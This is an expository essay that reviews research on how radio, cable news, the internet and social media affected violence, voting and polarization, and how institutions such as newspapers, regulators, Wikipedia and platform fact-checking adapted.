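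In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the broadcasts caused. The station's main transmitter stood on one of the country's highest mountains, and whether a village could receive the signal often depended on whether a hill was in the way. He compared each of 1,065 villages with others in its commune, the next larger district, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter.

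He measured participation by counting the people local courts later prosecuted, about 510,000. An increase of one standard deviation in radio coverage raised that number by 12 to 13 percent. He attributes about 51,000 participants nationwide, or 10 percent, to the station. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect.

Most of the broadcasts' effect on the organized militias was indirect. About 6,000 militia members joined because their own village could receive the station, and 16,000 more because neighboring villages could. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few influential people, who then went from village to village recruiting others. Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Reformation, when Luther's personal contacts carried his ideas into towns that already had his pamphlets. Yanagizawa-Drott found no spillover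 between villages for killings by people outside the militias.

These estimates are indirect, despite the precise numbers. Nobody recorded who listened to RTLM, and on average only 34 percent of households in the communes he studied owned a radio. Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of who took part. Even if the numbers are right, they measure what people did, which may not match what they believed. The broadcasters told Hutus that the authorities would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and threatened those who refused to help. Some listeners may have taken part out of greed or fear without believing that the Tutsis were plotting against them.

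### Father Coughlin

A broadcaster could divide an audience without controlling the state. Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest near Detroit who attacked bankers, Jews and eventually President Franklin Roosevelt. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, reports that 30 million people a week listened to him in the 1930s. Roosevelt won the 1936 election by a landslide, but Wang reports that Coughlin's broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote. As in Rwanda, the comparison relies on differences in signal caused by hills and other terrain. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered Roosevelt's share by about two percentage points, according to *Tianyi Wang*, a short ScienceNews profile of the economist.

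Coughlin had more influence on Catholics, who had a religious reason to trust him, and the effect lasted after he left the air. Branches of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, were also more likely to form in places with more exposure to his broadcasts. Campante and Hojman found that network radio was associated with less polarization in the same decade. The two results are compatible because CBS had dropped Coughlin in 1931 and he bought time on individual stations, which made him an alternative to the networks. American radio could bring most listeners closer together while one popular program drew a large minority away from the rest.

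### Cable news

Cable television ended the three networks' dominance by giving viewers dozens of channels. In the mid-1990s, Fox News and MSNBC joined CNN, the first 24-hour news channel. Fox News soon had a reputation for leaning right. MSNBC had no obvious slant for its first ten years, but began to offer more liberal programs around 2006.

Conservatives choose to watch Fox News, so its viewers' Republican votes do not show that it persuaded them. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, solved this problem by using channel numbers as an instrument, since people watch a channel more when it is near the start of the list. When cable companies added Fox News in the 1990s, they often gave it whatever position was free, which might be channel 25 in one town and 65 in another. Moving Fox News one standard deviation closer to the start of the list led people to watch it for about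 2.5 more minutes a week. This raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers whose habits changed. The estimate for MSNBC was close to zero but imprecise.

The method would fail if cable companies had given Fox News better channel positions in conservative towns. Martin and Yurukoglu found that channel position did not predict how a county had voted in 1996, before Fox News could have had much influence. It also did not predict how much Fox News was watched by satellite subscribers in the same town, who had a different channel lineup.

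To estimate the total effect, the researchers built a model in which people prefer news close to their own views, and their views gradually move toward those of the news they watch. A mildly conservative viewer might start watching Fox News, become more conservative and then like the channel even more. According to the model, the Republican vote without Fox News would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because more people were watching and the channel moved further right.

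The last figure is extrapolated far beyond what they measured. Average viewing was about 60 minutes a week, 24 times the 2.5 minutes in the natural experiment, and multiplying the 0.3-point effect by 24 gives 7.2 points. That simple calculation assumes that every additional minute is equally persuasive, and that loyal viewers respond the same way as people who watched because the channel was easy to find. Martin and Yurukoglu's model is more sophisticated, but it also relies on assumptions about viewing habits far outside the range of the experiment.

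Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news can explain about two-thirds of the increase in ideological polarization among the American public between 2000 and 2008. The increase was small, and ordinary Americans remained much less polarized than their representatives in Congress. Martin and Yurukoglu compared their model's prediction with a survey of the public, whereas Campante and Hojman measured polarization mainly by how representatives voted. The cable news estimate depends on people's taste for news they agree with. If viewers had not sorted themselves by opinion, the channels would not have polarized them in the same way.

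### The number of sources, who controls them and who chooses

Television first made American politics more moderate and later helped to polarize it. The growth in the number of sources, from three similar networks to many channels, can't fully explain this change, since German radio had different effects under two governments. We can use the three people at 2, 5 and 8 to separate the possible causes. In each case below, a person moves a third of the way toward the average of what they watch, except in the fourth row, where the station repels the person at 2, who moves one point away from it.

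| Stations | Who watches | Views afterwards | Average view | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 6 |
| One, at 5 | Everyone | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 2.7 |
| One, at 9 | Everyone | 4.3, 6.3, 8.3 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| One, at 9 | Everyone, but one person reacts against it | 1, 6.3, 8.3 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| Three, at 1, 5 and 9 | Each person watches the nearest | 1.7, 5, 8.3 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Three, at 1, 5 and 9 | Everyone watches all three equally | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 2.7 |

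A single station with extreme views draws people together just as much as one with moderate views, but it draws them toward the extreme. Whoever controls the station decides where they end up. If some listeners reject the message, as people in more tolerant German towns apparently did, a single source can leave a population more divided than before. Three stations increase disagreement more than one does only when people choose the station they already like.

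Real audiences are more complicated, and no researcher has varied the number of stations while keeping everything else the same. The three networks and the cable channels operated decades apart, under different broadcasting rules and in different party systems. The number of channels also did not determine every choice owners made. MSNBC had no obvious slant for a decade, in the same crowded market as Fox News. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News would have had more viewers if it had been much closer to the center, although a smaller, more devoted audience may have been worth more to advertisers and cable companies.

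More channels can still protect a population from a single powerful owner. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, the owner of Fox News could have shifted the parties' 2008 vote shares by up to 16 percentage points by choosing a different slant, and the owner of CNN by up to 19. A single owner of all three cable news channels could have shifted them by 29.

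## What the internet and social media did: surveys and field experiments

Cable television gave viewers more channels, but professional broadcasters still ran them. The internet, and then social media, let almost anyone publish. In 2016, President Barack Obama complained that online misinformation made it "very difficult to have a common conversation" (quoted in Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, 2017). Many people now believe the internet broke a shared reality that newspapers and television had maintained.

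Most tests of this belief measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party as distinct from disagreement about policy. Surveys ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers then calculate:

affective polarization = average rating of people's own party − average rating of other parties

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculate in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024) that this gap grew in the United States from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The gap is an imperfect measure of shared belief, because Democrats and Republicans could detest each other and still accept the same facts.

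### Polarization by age and by country

Young Americans took up the internet sooner than older ones, so if it was the main cause of polarization, the young should have polarized faster. Boxell and colleagues checked this with face-to-face election surveys from 1996 to 2012. Their index combined nine measures of polarization, including the party thermometer and how often people voted for the same party for president and Congress.

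The polarization index rose more than seven times as much among Americans aged 75 or over (0.38) as among those aged 18 to 39 (0.05), although less than 20 percent of the older group used social media in 2012, compared with about 80 percent of the younger group. If polarization had grown in proportion to social media use, it would have grown at least four times as much among the young. The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, compares people over 65 with those under 40 and reaches the same conclusion. Its data extend to 2016, according to Brown University (2017). *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, by the same economists, shows that Donald Trump's gains over earlier Republican candidates were, if anything, largest among the groups least active online.

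Boxell and colleagues point out that the internet could still have polarized old people indirectly. Young people who became more extreme online might have elected more extreme politicians, or pushed newspapers and television to take sides. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they argue that such spillovers would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause. The internet might also have polarized the young while something else, such as cable news, polarized the old. But the index rose so little among the young that the internet's direct effect on them must have been small, unless some other change was drawing them together at the same time.

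The comparison of countries covers twelve rich democracies over about four decades. The gap grew fastest in the United States, by 5.6 points per decade. It grew more slowly in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and shrank in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. All twelve adopted the internet, so the internet does not always make people dislike their opponents more.

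But much of that period came before most people were online. After 2000, the estimated trend was upward in all twelve countries except Britain and Germany, which fits much better with the common view that the internet increases polarization. Yet Boxell and colleagues found no significant link between how fast polarization grew in a country and how fast its people took up online news. The strongest link was with polarization among politicians, though politicians may have been following their voters.

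Twelve countries are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the internet. The trends also depend on question wording. In the United States, using a different thermometer question changed the estimated trend by 1.2 points per decade. Even with a perfect measure of polarization, researchers could not isolate the internet's effect, because immigration, party strategy and television were changing in the same years.

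### Mobile internet and trust in government

Studies of affective polarization don't show whether people still trust the same sources. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2022) studied trust in one such source, government, as 3G mobile networks spread and made it practical to use the internet on a phone. They used surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

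Guriev and colleagues found that, on average, people's approval of their government fell as mobile internet reached their region. This happened only where the government did not censor the internet, and the effect was stronger where the government censored newspapers and television. Approval fell partly because people learned about real corruption. After revelations such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, mobile internet raised approval.

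People therefore lost confidence in their governments partly because their beliefs had become more accurate. This is almost the reverse of American television in the 1960s, when viewers shared a slanted picture of events. The average effect on approval doesn't show whether people also came to disagree more. If approval falls from 60 to 50 percent, the population becomes more evenly split, but if it falls from 50 to 40 percent, a majority now agrees that the government is doing badly.

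As 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties that opposed the whole political establishment gained them. Other opposition parties did not gain votes. Voters who only wanted a different government could have chosen one of those other parties, so some of the voters who switched to populists had probably lost confidence in the established parties in general.

### Paying people to leave

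Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers decide at random who gets a changed feed or leaves a platform. These are the main ones in the United States:

| Change | Year | Participants | Duration | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook | 2018 | About 1,700 | 4 weeks | No clear change |
| Leaving Facebook or Instagram | 2020 | About 35,000 | 6 weeks | Close to zero |
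| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Turning X's algorithm on or off | 2023 | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No measurable change |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | 2024 | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer toward the other party |
| More hostile posts on X | 2024 | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 points colder toward the other party |
| Five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | 2024–25 | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 points smaller |

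In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues, including Gentzkow, offered Facebook users money to deactivate their accounts around the midterm elections. They randomized only people who would accept $102 or less, so the results may not apply to users who were more attached to the site. Those who deactivated became less polarized on policy but also knew less about the news. They may have become less polarized partly because they heard less about the subjects on which the parties disagreed.

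In the larger experiment in 2020, people who left Facebook recognized fewer current events but were slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, according to Li, Bond and colleagues' (2026) summary in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*. Facebook had apparently been both informing and misinforming its users. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, in which people who left also knew less about the news. Across the studies the paper combines, leaving Facebook improved well-being slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations.

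### Changing what people see

Online polarization is often blamed on echo chambers, in which people hear only from those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured how common these were among all active American adults on Facebook in 2020. The median user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 percent from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. But only about 7 percent of the posts the median user saw were about politics.

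The researchers then reduced the share of like-minded content in some users' feeds from 53.7 to 36.2 percent for three months around the presidential election. Participants saw less uncivil language, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of eight measures, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Content from neutral sources replaced much of the like-minded content, so participants saw only modestly more from their political opponents.

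Seeing more opposing views might not have reduced polarization. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes one experiment in which seeing opposing views on Twitter increased polarization, and another in which seeing opposing news on Facebook reduced it. The review also reports that most studies linked digital media to more polarization, but a count of studies doesn't show how large the effect is.

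Another part of the 2020 project replaced the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, reports that people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Reducing reshared posts on Facebook made no difference to attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

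These results seemed to clear the algorithms, but a later experiment on X suggests why turning one off may be a poor test. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off had no effect on political views, as on Facebook. But when people who had been using the chronological feed switched to the algorithm, some of their views moved to the right:

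- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news organizations. It also led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching back to a chronological feed, so an algorithm's effects can persist after it is turned off. This part of the experiment included only about 1,200 people, who had chosen to avoid the algorithm and may differ from other users.

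Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. A feed can change what people believe about a war or a court case without changing how much they dislike the other party, so the null results for affective polarization do not rule out that social media weakened shared belief.

### Removing hostile posts

Like-minded sources post about many things besides politics, and little of what they post may be hostile. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues therefore targeted individual posts on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They wrote a browser extension that sent each user's feed to a large language model, which scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these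 features counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

After three days without changes, the extension spent a week either moving these posts far down the feed or adding more of them. People who saw fewer became warmer toward the opposing party, and those who saw more became colder. People who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more, but these emotional effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues recruited during a presidential campaign and accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, so the average user would probably have changed less. The plausible effect on warmth also ranged widely, from 0.15 to 4.06 points for those who saw fewer hostile posts.

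In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested whether such changes last. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used an extension to rerank posts on three platforms at once. Two of their five rankings reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount. One promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. Promoting the constructive posts without demoting the hostile ones did not have a statistically significant effect.

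Polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. The researchers compare the 1.5-point change on the thermometer to two and a half years of growth in American polarization, but it is only about 5 percent of the growth since 1978. Participants trusted people in general slightly more, but they did not know more about the news or become less supportive of political violence. The final survey had only 3,739 responses, although the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

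### Why an experiment on individuals can miss an effect on society

Everyone in these experiments, including those who left Facebook, lived in a country where millions of other people were still using social media. Their friends repeated what they had read there, and politicians still wrote speeches with online audiences in mind. We can divide the effect of social media into two parts:

total effect = effect of a person's own use + effect of everyone else's use

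Suppose social media has widened the gap between the parties by 10 points, 1 through what people see in their own feeds and 9 by making politicians and journalists more hostile. If researchers pay someone to leave, they remove only the 1 point. The other 9 affect both those who leave and those who stay, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal them. The experiment would correctly estimate the effect of one person leaving, but closing the platform to everyone could have ten times that effect.

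Indirect effects can be larger than direct ones, as Yanagizawa-Drott estimated for radio and militia recruitment in Rwanda. Stray and colleagues expect a platform that reranked everyone's feed to reduce polarization more than their extension did. Users who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have less reason to write them. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

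These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but nobody has measured it, and the experiments can't refute a claim that the indirect effect is large. Comparing whole regions, as Guriev and colleagues did, captures more of the influence people have on one another, but it misses anything that changes the whole country at once, such as a president who campaigns on social media.

Many participants in the 2020 experiments had been using Facebook for a decade, and had formed friendships and political loyalties there that a few weeks away would not undo. A short experiment can measure the effect of changing an experienced user's feed, but not how different that person would be if social media had never existed.

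### Did social media create popular views or reveal them?

In an October 2025 essay republished by Public Seminar, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that critics blame algorithms for opinions people already held. He accepts that algorithms reward sensational and divisive posts but thinks this explains little about recent politics. For most of history, he argues, wealthy and well-connected people decided what newspapers and broadcasters published. They kept out conspiracy theories and bigotry, but also conservative views on immigration and crime that many voters shared. Once anyone could publish, these views became visible, and politicians discovered how popular they were.

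Dan Williams cites research by Laurenz Guenther showing that, on cultural issues, the average European voter is as far from the average member of parliament as conservative members are from socialist ones. He also cites Joseph Uscinski and others, who found that conspiracy theories are no more common than they used to be. If so, educated people who see such theories online are learning what others have long believed.

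The political scientist Francis Fukuyama puts more of the blame on competition for attention. He argues that influencers need an audience, and sober, well-informed posts don't attract one. Brian Klaas, also a political scientist, argues that fragmented media and algorithms designed to maximize engagement (clicks, likes, comments and time spent) lead people to produce and consume more bad information, which then misleads voters. On these accounts, platforms reward people for becoming more extreme.

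The evidence on engagement is mixed. Stray and colleagues cite several studies, including a field experiment on toxic content, in which hostile, moralizing or sensational posts attracted more engagement. But Piccardi and colleagues found that the polarizing posts they targeted attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts. Both kinds of political posts attracted more engagement than posts on other subjects, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement could still show people more hostility by showing them more politics.

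Dan Williams thinks platforms succeed by ruthlessly satisfying demand. If that is right, people should spend less time on a platform when researchers replace the posts its algorithm selected. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. X's existing mix of posts was apparently not the best at holding people's attention. But participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, so they did not necessarily prefer the new rankings.

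The evidence supports his argument better on false beliefs. Li and colleagues asked two panels of Americans to judge whether claims that had recently spread on social media were true. One panel judged claims about the 2020 election and the other judged claims about COVID-19. The researchers also tracked how long participants spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored about 0.75, and those who used the platforms more did no worse. Li and colleagues caution that a small group who read a lot of false information could be an exception, and that time spent on a site does not show what someone read there.

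Some of the evidence fits neither account completely. X's algorithm changed people's views, so it did more than reveal them. But the changes were a few percentage points, too small to explain the rise of populism by themselves. Revealing existing opinions also can't explain why Americans' dislike of the opposing party has doubled since 1978, especially since that dislike was growing before social media existed.

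Making opinions visible can still change politics without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a third of a town opposes immigration, but each thinks hardly anyone else does. They may keep quiet and vote for a mainstream party. If they see on social media how many others agree, they may speak openly and support a party that shares their view. A survey of private opinions would find no change, even though the town no longer appeared to agree. The shared reality of the broadcast era may have been partly an agreement about what people could say in public.

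To test this idea, researchers would need to measure both what people believe and what they think others believe. Stray and colleagues asked participants how widely they thought others supported political violence, and found that changing participants' feeds had no effect on their answers. This is only a weak test of Dan Williams's argument, because participants had already spent years learning from social media what other people thought.

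## How institutions adapted to newspapers, broadcasting and the internet

Experiments that last a few months can't show whether a society eventually learns to handle a new technology. Lasting institutions for print mostly took a century or more to develop. American radio had a regulator within about seven years of its first regular broadcasts. Newspapers took much longer to stop serving political parties, and online platforms are still replacing the systems they built to deal with false claims.

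### Newspapers leave the parties

In 1870 most American newspapers openly belonged to a party. Politicians supported some of them with printing contracts and gave their editors government jobs. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, tracked the daily papers of 152 large cities as this changed:

| Share calling themselves independent | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 |
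|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of papers | 11% | 30% | 35% | 34% | 45% | 62% |
| Of circulation | 26% | 53% | 51% | 42% | 52% | 73% |
| Of papers, narrower definition | 11% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 34% | 40% |

The narrower definition leaves out papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". On either definition, most of the growth came in the 1870s and after 1900. Until 1910 it came mainly from new papers, with 227 starting as independents and a net 82 existing papers converting. In the 1910s conversions outnumbered new independent papers 62 to 26.

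In 1870, 53 percent of cities with a daily newspaper had both Republican and Democratic papers but no independent one. By 1920, only 8 percent did.

Newspaper language also became less abusive. In the 1850s the word "slander" appeared in newspapers about one-twelfth as often as the neutral word "January", and by the 1920s only one-thirtieth as often. Gentzkow and colleagues also compared the coverage of two scandals. In 1872, newspapers reported that congressmen had taken shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railroad construction company, as bribes. Many Republican papers left out the early news, and the Albany *Evening Journal* called the story a libel "invented by knaves" but "retailed by fools." In the 1920s, when a member of a Republican cabinet took bribes to lease the navy's oil reserves at Teapot Dome, some Republican papers still held back stories but no longer abused the accusers. Most city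 residents could also read about the scandal in an independent paper.

### Why independence paid

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change by the growing cost of leaving out news. In their model, an owner prints a story when

extra readers × (advertising revenue per reader − cost of printing a copy) + political value of the story to the owner > 0

A story has negative political value to the owner if it hurts his party. Suppose a scandal would attract 10,000 extra readers and the newspaper makes half a cent of profit on each. The story would earn $50, so an owner who would pay $80 to protect his party leaves it out. If the city grows and the story attracts 20,000 extra readers, it earns $100 and he prints it. He would also print it for 10,000 extra readers if cheaper paper raised the profit on each to one cent.

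After manufacturers began making paper from wood pulp in 1867, the real price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910. This mattered because the paper in a copy of the 1851 *New York Times* had cost about a cent, as much as the newspaper sold for. Faster presses cut the fixed cost per page to a fifteenth of its 1870 level by 1890. Nationwide circulation rose from 2.6 million in 1870 to 33 million in 1920, and independent newspapers' share of it grew fastest in the cities that gained the most people.

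The economic explanation is good but incomplete. Some of the best-selling papers of the 1890s, including William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal*, were loudly partisan, so partisanship could also be profitable. Politics was also changing. State governments took over printing ballots from the parties, and civil service reform reduced the number of jobs that parties could give to friendly editors.

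A newspaper could also call itself independent without being impartial. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, therefore measured what papers printed. They counted the pages that mentioned each party's rallies, conventions, committees and so on, and calculated the Republican share. Between 1880 and 1900, Republican rallies made up 76 percent of rally mentions in Republican papers and 35 percent in Democratic ones.

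Among 414 long-lived papers, the overall gap between Republican and Democratic papers in the same state averaged 26 percentage points in 1884–1890 and 15 points in 1914–1920. It did not reach zero until 1974–1980, so more than half of the decline came after the period that Gentzkow and colleagues studied. Hirano and Snyder found that local population and wealth accounted for only a small part of the decline, though these are crude substitutes for a paper's advertising revenue. The spread of radio and television was not clearly related to the decline.

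In its *Canons of Journalism* (1922), the American Society of Newspaper Editors asked journalists to keep opinion out of news reports. The canons describe partisanship in the news columns as "subversive of a fundamental principle of the profession," according to the text in Yarmouth Schools' *Student Publications*. Most big-city papers already called themselves independent by 1922, so the canons can't have started the move away from partisanship. They may have helped it continue by giving reporters a standard to cite against an owner who wanted a story slanted.

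### Why radio got a regulator so quickly

The United States had 30 broadcasting stations in 1922 and 556 a year later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Two stations that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. The Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, tried to assign frequencies under a 1912 law written for wireless telegraphy, but in 1926 a court ruled that he could not punish a station for ignoring him. Hoover asked broadcasters to regulate themselves, and most did not. A station that moved to a clearer frequency gained listeners, even if it interfered with the station already there.

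In February 1927, Congress passed the Radio Act, which created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In its first report, the commission said it had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, or about eight on each (Federal Radio Commission, 1927). It quickly removed 41 American stations from channels assigned to Canada and moved 129 that were broadcasting between the authorized frequencies. The Communications Act of 1934 transferred the commission's powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took over regulation of telephones and telegraphs.

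Scarce frequencies made this speed possible. Anyone with a radio could hear the interference, and people could want it fixed without agreeing on which programs were true. Broadcasters needed a regulator too, because their stations were worth little if listeners couldn't hear them. The regulator had only a few hundred stations to oversee and could enforce its decisions by refusing to renew a license. Pamphlets differ in all these respects. A false pamphlet does not make other pamphlets unreadable, and its printer needs no share of a limited resource.

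Henry Bellows, one of the commissioners, warned of the danger in this power in a speech in April 1927. Unlike newspapers, he pointed out, stations were limited to a very low number. The law forbade the commission to censor programs, yet choosing who could broadcast amounted to "a censorship of the most extraordinary kind."

Britain solved the same problem differently. The Post Office set up the British Broadcasting Company in 1922, and a ten-shilling license fee from listeners helped to fund it from 1923. It became a public corporation on January 1, 1927, on a government committee's recommendation, according to the Science Museum Group's *British Broadcasting Corporation*. The BBC had a monopoly and carried no advertising, and its first director-general, John Reith, put education ahead of entertainment. Britain and the United States settled on opposite systems within two months of each other.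 Scarcity gave governments a reason and the means to act, but it did not determine whether listeners would have one national source or hundreds of commercial ones.

### The fairness doctrine

American regulators soon began to judge how stations handled controversy. The radio commission declared in 1929 that the public interest required "free and fair competition of opposing views", and it sometimes refused licenses on those grounds. From 1940 the FCC barred station owners from broadcasting their own opinions. It dropped that ban in 1949 and set out what became known as the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views on them.

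The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969. A station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused to let Cook reply. The Court ruled that the government could require a reply because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one.

The doctrine probably made broadcasting blander as well as more balanced. The FCC rarely punished a station for ignoring an issue, but it did punish stations for covering one without all the relevant views. Stations were therefore safest avoiding controversy, according to the FCC's 1985 findings, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Fairness Doctrine*. In 1987 the FCC decided that the doctrine violated free speech and that scarcity no longer justified it because the number of outlets had grown. Congress had already passed a bill to write the doctrine into law,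 but President Ronald Reagan vetoed it.

Talk radio then grew rapidly, most of it conservative. Rush Limbaugh's program went national in 1988 and was on 610 stations by 1993. *From the Dial to the Aisle* (Pienkny, 2025) estimates talk radio's political effect from the fact that talk shows had more room to grow where few people listened to them in 1980. The quarter of counties with the most predicted growth moved 4.1 percentage points toward Republicans in presidential elections, relative to the quarter with the least. The two groups' votes had not been moving apart before 1987.

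This is fairly good evidence that talk radio changed votes, but weaker evidence about the effect of repealing the Fairness Doctrine. The repeal applied everywhere at once, while satellites were making national programs much cheaper. Pienkny compares places with more and less growth in talk radio, which can't show how much of that growth would have happened without the repeal. The doctrine also hadn't kept partisan programs off the air. ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* describes research on conservative shows that spread while the doctrine was in force. Republican candidates for Congress gained almost two points in counties where the shows were newly broadcast.

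### Wikipedia's rule about sources

In 1997 the Supreme Court refused to let Congress regulate the web like broadcasting, partly because the web has no shortage of frequencies. Volunteers produced the earliest successful response to unreliable information online.

Wikipedia opened in 2001 as an encyclopedia that anyone could edit. By 2003 its editors had written a rule, called verifiability, that readers must be able to check what an article says against a reliable published source. Another rule barred editors from adding their own research. Editors who disagree about a fact can then argue about which source to use, which is often easier to settle. False claims still got through. In 2005 an anonymous user falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed up for about four months. Wikipedia responded by requiring people to register before creating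 an article and by adopting stricter rules for biographies of living people.

Later that year the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 science entries, and they found about four errors per entry in Wikipedia and three in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Britannica disputed the method. Still, coming that close was remarkable for a site that was under five years old and let almost anyone edit it.

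Wikipedia depends on older institutions because its editors mostly cite newspapers, books and peer-reviewed journals. This helped it develop quickly, but a reader who distrusts those sources has little reason to trust an article built from them. In October 2025 Elon Musk, who accuses Wikipedia of left-wing bias, launched Grokipedia, a rival written mostly by AI.

### Platforms hire fact-checkers, then drop them

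Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after critics accused it of spreading false stories during the presidential election. When a checker rated a post false, Facebook attached a warning and showed the post to fewer people. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of its parent company Meta, announced that the program would end in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created.

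Experiments only partly support that complaint. Cameron Martel and David Rand reported in 2024 that warning labels reduced Americans' belief in false headlines by about 28 percent on average. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the labels still reduced belief by about 13 percent. Labels can therefore make beliefs more accurate even when many people distrust the institution behind them. Companies must weigh that benefit against a lasting conflict with one political party, and after Donald Trump's reelection Meta evidently decided that the benefit was not worth the conflict.

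Meta's replacement copied Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) began testing in 2021 and showed to all American users from October 2022. Volunteers write short corrections and rate one another's. The program estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both find helpful:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

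Suppose half the raters have a viewpoint of −1 and half +1, the average rating is 0.5, and everyone is equally generous. If both groups give a note the top rating of 1, its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. If one group gives another note 1 and the other group gives it 0, the program attributes the whole difference to viewpoint, so the note's helpfulness is 0. X generally publishes notes with a helpfulness score above 0.4, so it would publish only the first note.

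Community Notes on X is unusual among the institutions in this history because it requires agreement between opposing groups before it publishes a note. This requirement slows notes down and often prevents them from appearing at all. Roughly nine in ten proposed notes are never published. Isaac Slaughter, Martin Saveski and two colleagues estimated in 2025 that a published note cut later reposts by about 46 percent, but total reposts over the life of the post by only about 12 percent. By those figures, roughly three-quarters of the reposts had usually happened before the note appeared.

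### The Digital Services Act

The European Union regulates online platforms' procedures. Its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applied to the largest platforms from August 2023 and to nearly all others from February 2024. A platform must give reasons when it removes a post and let the user appeal. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess whether their services create risks, such as harm to elections or public health, pay for independent audits, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

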